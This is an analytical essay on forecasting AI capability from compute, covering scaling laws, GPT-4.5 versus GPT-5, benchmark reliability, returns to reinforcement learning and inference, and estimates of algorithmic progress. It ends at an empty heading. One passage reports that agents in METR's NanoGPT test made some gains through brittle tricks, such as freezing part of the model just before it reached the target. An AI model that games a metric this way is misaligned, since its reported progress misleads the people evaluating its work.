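Developers now use small models to predict how well a large model will perform before they train it. In 2024 Meta's researchers did this for their largest Llama 3 model on a school science test. They first used small models to relate compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answer. They then related that probability to accuracy, also using Meta's earlier Llama 2 models. The small models were trained with several thousand times less compute than the final one, and the prediction was only slightly too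 low.

Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested extrapolations across a tenfold increase in compute. Predictions of the overall score on a set of difficult tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 for individual tasks. Ho and colleagues, who cite this work, describe scores as following a rough S-shape as compute grows, and warn that forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part. A forecaster can be fairly confident that ten times more compute will raise average scores. It is much harder to predict whether it will produce a particular skill that no model yet has, and forecasts of automated research depend on such skills.

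### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, are the best-known case in which the model trained with more compute was not the better one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the training run used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on the need to spread the run over several clusters to pursue "another 10x jump". GPT-5 came out about six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute.

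On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. OpenAI took almost two years and a large increase in compute to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly bigger, but it took OpenAI only half a year and a smaller training run.

Some commentators concluded that pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. If returns to pre-training had diminished, GPT-4.5's loss should have been higher than the scaling law predicted. A disappointing coding score is weak evidence of diminished returns, because developers can raise coding scores by training on programming tasks after pre-training.

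GPT-4.5's increase in training compute may have been too small to impress people. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-4.5 used closer to ten times that of GPT-4. Users who expected a full generation's increase got about half of one on a logarithmic scale. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to stay on the old trend.

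Epoch AI's own explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reasoning methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, so tripling post-training would add $4 million, while tripling pre-training would add $400 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold with no loss of performance, but it based this figure on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks.

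OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and training data to do so, because experiments on large models are slow and expensive and competitors were catching up. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

A small step and limited post-training are together enough to explain what happened, so the case is poor evidence that pre-training is no longer worthwhile. It is much better evidence that total training compute predicts capability badly when developers change how they divide it. A cleaner test, which only OpenAI could run, would give GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5 and compare the two.

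The comparison also covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably used more compute than developing GPT-4.5. The figures for the final run leave out any larger model that OpenAI may have used to write training data, as they do for distilled models.

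### How far to trust the measures

The conversion from compute to ECI points relies on an index that Epoch AI keeps revising. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to its *Publications*. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. The two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model's score can shift between editions even when its benchmark results have not changed. Subtracting a score in one edition from a score in another therefore counts part of the revision as progress. At 14 points a year, a two-point shift would look like about seven weeks of progress.

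The ECI's inputs have changed too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. METR's time horizons are among the benchmarks, so agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were independent. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, including how long the model reasons, so part of any rise in the index can come from inference compute.

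Scores near the top of a benchmark are hard to interpret, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Using Epoch AI's slope for ARC-AGI, a rise from 95% to 99% corresponds to about eight ECI points, while a rise of four percentage points near the middle of the scale corresponds to less than one. A few faulty questions can therefore distort a comparison between the best models. Epoch AI had to rescale scores on the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, after finding errors in about 40% of the problems. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them.

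Developers can also tune models to the tests. Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers. To check for this, it runs its own evaluations and collects independent results, which guards against selective reporting but not against training that targets a well-known benchmark. In November 2026 it tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

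Time horizons have a more natural unit but very wide margins of error. METR's January note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to set a firm upper limit on its horizon. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

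Errors in the human times may inflate the estimates. METR (2026) judged in March that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Horizons at the reliability many jobs require are even harder to measure. According to the January note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

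The choice of tasks matters more than any of these corrections. METR found that horizons on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were a small and biased sample of its peers. A biased sample affects the length of the horizons more than their rate of growth, since timing faster engineers on every task would shorten all the horizons together. The objection to the tasks is harder to answer. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, rarely penalise mistakes and involve no other people, and an ability that such tasks don't test could improve more slowly without affecting the trend.

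In its November update, METR tried to address both the ceiling and the narrow range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that can be scored automatically, so benchmarks made of such tasks probably overstate how much each increase in compute has improved general ability.

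## Do reinforcement learning and inference compute pay off in the same way?

The scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, but developers now use much of their compute for reinforcement learning and inference. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass tests. At inference, a user can let the model reason for longer, or make several attempts and keep the best. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, whereas someone pays for inference every time the model does a task. The evidence suggests that compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference doesn't improve capabilities at the same rate, though forecasters who add it all together as one number assume that it does.

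### The curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked whether short training runs could predict long ones. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them, meaning the average share of attempts that were correct. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

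R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, B is the steepness of the climb, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2, values close to those in the study. With a tenth of C_mid, it gains less than half a percentage point. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice C_mid and 59.6% at ten times C_mid. Nearly all the gain falls within a hundredfold range of compute, and beyond that range more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

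Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceilings estimated from three repeated runs agreed to within about two percentage points. Based on the chips' peak speed, the longest run used at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The study therefore covers a much smaller scale than the leading companies work at.

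Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a different formula for turning rewards into updates also raised it substantially. Larger batches of problems and longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other changes, such as keeping the chips busier while the model wrote its answers, mainly brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. However, when Khatri and colleagues reversed one change at a time in their final recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, which suggests that several of the changes overlap.

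The ceiling is hard to predict before a training run reaches it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the data almost perfectly, because most training runs end before performance levels off. Extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. A forecaster with data from the middle of the curve therefore can't tell whether the next tenfold increase will add as much as the last one or very little. The ceiling also depends on the model and the training problems, and developers keep changing both.

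### How much a reward can teach

Ord's more basic reason to expect poor returns is that a reward carries very little information, as he argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the model sees the right answer after predicting each token (a word or part of a word). Identifying one token among the roughly 100,000 a model uses takes about 16 bits of information. A model that already predicts well learns less from each token, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits for most of training.

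In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model receives at most one bit of information per attempt: whether it succeeded. Ord assumes that attempts by models of o1's generation ran to more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour or two might write a million tokens for the same bit. Pre-training provides 30,000 times more information per token than the first case and 3 million times more than the second.

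A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, because the result is easier to predict. Training a model to be very reliable is therefore especially slow by this measure.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. Developers can give partial credit, which carries more information than pass or fail. The figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn. Some bits are worth far more than others, and the exact wording of a careless internet comment, for example, is useless to almost everyone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much these differences in value matter. According to Khatri and colleagues, its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. At one bit per 10,000 tokens,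 it would have received about a millionth as much information from reinforcement learning as from pre-training. Yet DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models better at the tasks developers select without broadening their abilities, whereas pre-training on internet text taught them thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. If he is right, benchmark gains from reinforcement learning are weaker evidence of untested abilities than gains from pre-training were. METR's finding that models do worse on work that calls for judgment fits this hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because developers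 may have trained less on such work. Khatri and colleagues could not test it, since they trained on mathematics and code and evaluated their models on similar problems.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only draws out what it had already learned in pre-training. One way to test this is to give the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

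1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time seems unable to solve it when given a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this comparison in 2025 on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

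An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 30% with one attempt, but falls from 92% to 50% with 256 attempts.

One objection is that a model with enough attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning to guard against this, but checking every answer this way is impractical.

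The main experiment on the other side is ProRL, in which researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than was usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training used about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing skills and longer training on varied tasks adds new ones. However, ProRL's model was tiny, and a small base model leaves more for later training to add.

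The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The base model could never have done the task in practice, even if training only drew out abilities it already had at each step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accordingly treats many of METR's tasks as ones that reinforcement learning made possible, and that models could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

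If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, pre-training limits what it can achieve, and developers would eventually have to train larger base models to make further progress. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling for a larger model, which is consistent with this. But a larger model might also learn new skills more easily, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

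### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Developers usually plot these gains against compute on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI did for o1, so a straight line means that steady gains require exponentially more compute. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) is about such charts.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads the inference-compute panel of OpenAI's o1 chart as showing that a hundredfold increase in compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. If the 20% score cost $1 a question, a score of about 50% would cost $10 and a score of 80% would cost $100. The first 30 points would cost an extra $9 and the next 30 an extra $90, although the two steps look identical on the chart. Each doubling of the budget adds about nine points, until the curve flattens near the top.

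The other panel shows compute for reinforcement learning, where a hundredfold increase raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats this slope as half as steep as the one for inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. Extrapolating directly from the percentages gives a factor nearer 4,000, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. A later curve for OpenAI's o3 rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is closer to Ord's figure.

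Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute, about one GPT generation, has roughly the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take a millionfold increase in its compute to match one generation.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still inexpensive at first because it started from almost no compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and o3 could have raised the total cost of training by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord concluded in October 2025 that these inexpensive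 gains would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase.

Epoch AI finds the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had only a few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. With the recipe from Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply as with GRPO, an earlier method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so its early curves may understate what is possible.

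Ord's conversion also conflicts with Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5. Under Ord's rule, a developer would need 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match a tripling of pre-training compute, whereas Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute would be enough. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, and the returns may have been highest at the start, but a ninefold gap is large for two estimates of roughly the same thing. Without published compute figures, outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

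### Larger inference budgets

The public evidence on inference is much better. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, and added results from two cybersecurity tests. On the main benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets, and let models submit answers repeatedly. Performance on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

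*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so part of any measured acceleration can depend on the token budget the evaluator chose.

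These gains depend on whether the model can detect that it is succeeding. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In one half of the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt once one was correct. The cybersecurity tests also confirmed when a model had succeeded. Few users can provide such a check on real work, so the highest scores overstate what most users would get from the same budget.

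AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional, but in these round figures tokens rise much faster than human time. If they do rise faster, agents lose some of their cost advantage as tasks get longer.

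### Does a new capability stay expensive?

Ord argues that the costs of inference change the economics of scaling. In his analysis, the first reasoning models gained most of their performance from writing about 30 times more tokens, and users pay for those tokens on every task. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, but not the cost of inference. Companies also need enough chips to run that much inference for every customer.

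Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but doubts that the resulting cost will persist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs across tasks fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips. At that rate, a capability that is 100 times too expensive to be useful would become affordable in two to three years.

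Epoch AI adds that these estimates may overstate progress. Small models trained by distillation do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

Epoch AI measures the price of a fixed capability, which falls quickly, while Ord is mainly concerned with the price of the newest capability, which can rise with every generation. Epoch AI's figure matters more for most businesses, because they can wait for the price to fall. A laboratory that wants to use its newest model to speed up its own research has to pay the initial price for a large amount of use. So even if a forecast correctly predicts when AI will first be able to do some kind of work, automating that work widely may still be too expensive for years afterward.

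### Measuring agents by what they spend

If performance depends on the budget, a single score doesn't show how an agent would do with more or less money. In a July note, METR (2026) proposes describing an agent by a curve, s_A(x), its score after spending x dollars, and comparing it with a human curve, s_H(x). McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Measuring only the cost of reaching a fixed score would miss this, because that cost would capture all the progress only if newer models just did the same work more cheaply, shifting their curves to the left.

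One measure in the note is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people would with the same money. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, at a cost of about $2,500, to make training 1% faster.

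METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 on each run, including chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of the Opus 4.8 speed-up and 50% of the GPT-5.5 speed-up came from changes worth accepting. Some of the other changes were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

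The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own check shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The dollar figures are therefore much less certain than the finding that the agents' returns flattened. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, thinks this pattern is common. Agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running one again yields little that the first run missed.

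AISI, by contrast, found that performance keeps rising over tens of millions of tokens, but it tested a different kind of task. Its cybersecurity tasks have a known solution and a clear signal of success, whereas people had already spent two years improving NanoGPT, and some of the recent improvements came from AI. Frontier research is probably more like NanoGPT in this respect. But METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might get much better returns.

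### Undisclosed compute and the supply of tasks

Almost no leading developer publishes how much compute it uses for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published a figure, but xAI's chart gives only a rough comparison with pre-training. Outside researchers can measure the returns to inference compute by buying tokens, but they can't rerun a company's reinforcement learning. They have to estimate its returns from charts with missing numbers or from much smaller academic experiments.

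Developers also publish little about the tasks they train models on, which researchers call environments. An environment includes the problem, the software the model works in and the program that scores the result. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied environments have probably driven much of the progress in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3. Nobody outside the companies knows how many good environments exist, what they cost to build or how often their scoring is wrong.

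The supply of training problems matters because models use them up. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, using more compute meant repeating the same problems. The model learned nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeeded or all failed, and the researchers permanently dropped any problem it solved at least 90% of the time. As a model improves, its developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder problems that the model can sometimes solve. A laboratory without them could multiply its reinforcement-learning compute and gain very little, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the method had reached its limit or the laboratory had run out of suitable problems.

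## How fast do better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed?

Published estimates of software progress range from about 2.5 to 60 times a year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability is divided by that factor each year. After three years at the lower rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the higher rate, the developer would need about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed could supply in less than three weeks. Small datasets explain some of the disagreement, and much of the rest arises because researchers use the term "software progress" for different quantities.

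### The least compute at a fixed capability

The most direct way to measure these gains is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute used to reach it over time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell by 97.7% in seven years. That is a 43-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown thought efficiency was easy to measure because every experiment produces a curve of performance against training. Outsiders who study today's language models seldom see those curves, so they compare finished models and estimate the compute.

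Lifland made one such comparison in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, did better on standard tests and took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute had fallen 5.9-fold, which converts to an annual rate as follows:

5.9^(12/21) ≈ 2.8

The rate at equal capability should be somewhat higher, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

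Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applied the method to many models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores five points apart, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median line showed a 16-fold reduction per year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, showed a reduction of nearly 60-fold.

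Researchers can also apply this method indirectly, using prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Competition and cheaper chips caused part of that fall. To exclude these effects, the researchers looked only at open models and divided by the decline in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. This figure is for inference, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate. For example, a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, without saving any training compute.

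### Fitting capability to compute and time

Comparing models at a single capability threshold uses only a few of them. A researcher can use all of them by fitting an equation in which capability depends on both compute and date. Suppose that in one family of models, all trained with the same methods, each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a capability score. A year later, the best new model has ten times the compute of the old best and scores 9 points higher. Compute accounts for 5 of those points, so the other 4 must come from better software. Since 4 points is four-fifths of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, software efficiency improved by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

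Ho and colleagues did the same with the capability scores behind the ECI:

c = k · ln(C) + b

annual software gain = exp(Δb / k)

The slope k is the gain in capability from more training compute, and Δb is the yearly rise in software quality, b. Ho and colleagues estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, which come from three generations with one training recipe each. They got k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so software efficiency rose about sixfold a year. With training compute held constant, better software would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year that the best models gained.

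An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others (2024), fitted loss rather than benchmark scores. It added two efficiency factors to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A / (N · q_N)^α + B / (D · q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a developer uses each, and Ho and Besiroglu assumed that both factors grow exponentially over time. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho's essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that such a fit in effect averages over levels of capability, so researchers don't have to choose one. But the fit needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

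The most recent figure, about 2.5 times a year, combines both methods. Tadepalli (2026) calculated it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by pooling four estimates, mainly to measure inference efficiency. He notes that existing sources disagree by an order of magnitude, and the rate is the largest source of uncertainty in his analysis of whether AI research could accelerate itself.

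| Estimate | Method | Data | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu, 2024 | Loss fitted to model size, data and date | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025 | Price of a fixed score, less hardware gains | Open models, inference only | About 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%, for one science benchmark) |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Slope from model families | Capability scores, mostly pre-training compute | 6 | 1 to 50 (across families) |
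| Ho and colleagues, alternative fit | Capability fitted to compute and date together | Capability scores, mostly pre-training compute | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher for MIRI, December 2025 | Least compute at fixed scores | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement from the literature | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
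| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four estimates pooled | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much narrower range, 2 to 6 times a year, from a single 2024 study. Figures near 3 can also look better supported than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months. But Epoch AI's covers pre-training up to 2023, the one from prices covers running open models, and the third is a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so their agreement may be partly luck.

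### Compute and software improved together

The efficiency gain estimated in the worked example above depends heavily on the 5 points credited to compute, although the evidence that the newer model is better does not. If a tenfold increase in compute added 3 points, software would account for 6 of the 9 points, and software efficiency would have risen 100-fold. If it added 7 points, software would account for only 2, and efficiency would have risen 1.9-fold.

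A general list of models is not enough to determine the slope, because developers enlarged their training runs and improved their methods over the same years. Ho and colleagues got very different answers from similar data depending on how they dealt with this identification problem. When they drew one line through all the models regardless of date, they credited compute with some of the gains from software, and so estimated software progress at only 2.7 times a year. When they fitted compute and date together, the estimate was 20 times a year, but the two are so closely correlated that this fit separates their effects poorly.

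Using families of models avoids the problem in principle, since every model in a family has the same software, but the estimates rest on very few models. The Llama 2 models gave an estimate of 4x per year and the Llama 3.1 models gave 20x, because extra compute appeared to help the Llama 3.1 models less. Ho and colleagues don't know why and are more suspicious of the higher figure. The method also assumes that a slope measured on Meta's models holds for every other developer's models.

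### Laboratories differ in quality

In the equation that Ho and Besiroglu used, software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this is hard to believe, because it would mean, for example, that Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI in the same year, or xAI better ones than academics.

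Differences in quality would do little harm if they had nothing to do with the size of training runs. But a laboratory decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work, perhaps in smaller experiments. Whitfill shows the effect in a simplified version of the equation that leaves out model size and irreducible loss:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

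Y is the year and Y₀ the starting year. The last term, ε, is the unobserved amount by which a laboratory's methods are better than that year's average. The rate of software progress is β_year divided by β. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the researcher attributes some of their advantage to data, and so overestimates β and underestimates software progress. If they instead need less data to stay ahead, both errors are reversed.

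Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and Besiroglu. When the true rate was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% if the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93% if it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much quality varies, which he had to assume.

One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and Besiroglu overstated software progress. They estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold algorithms fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference means that they overstated the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of nine. A threefold yearly gain, which is a growth rate of 1.10 in natural logarithms, would fall to 0.12, or about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and Besiroglu themselves attributed the gap to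 the scale of the language models in their dataset.

Ho later accepted in the essay for Epoch AI that the assumption of equal quality is clearly false and that Whitfill's objection could be devastating. He still thinks software improves severalfold each year, because different methods and individual cases both suggest it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year. This comparison is useful support because it covers five years at equal compute and doesn't need a regression to separate data from software. It would overstate progress, though, if OpenAI trained the newer model partly on a larger model's outputs. The agreement between methods is less persuasive, since Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that laboratories chose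 to train.

### A fivefold saving in a month

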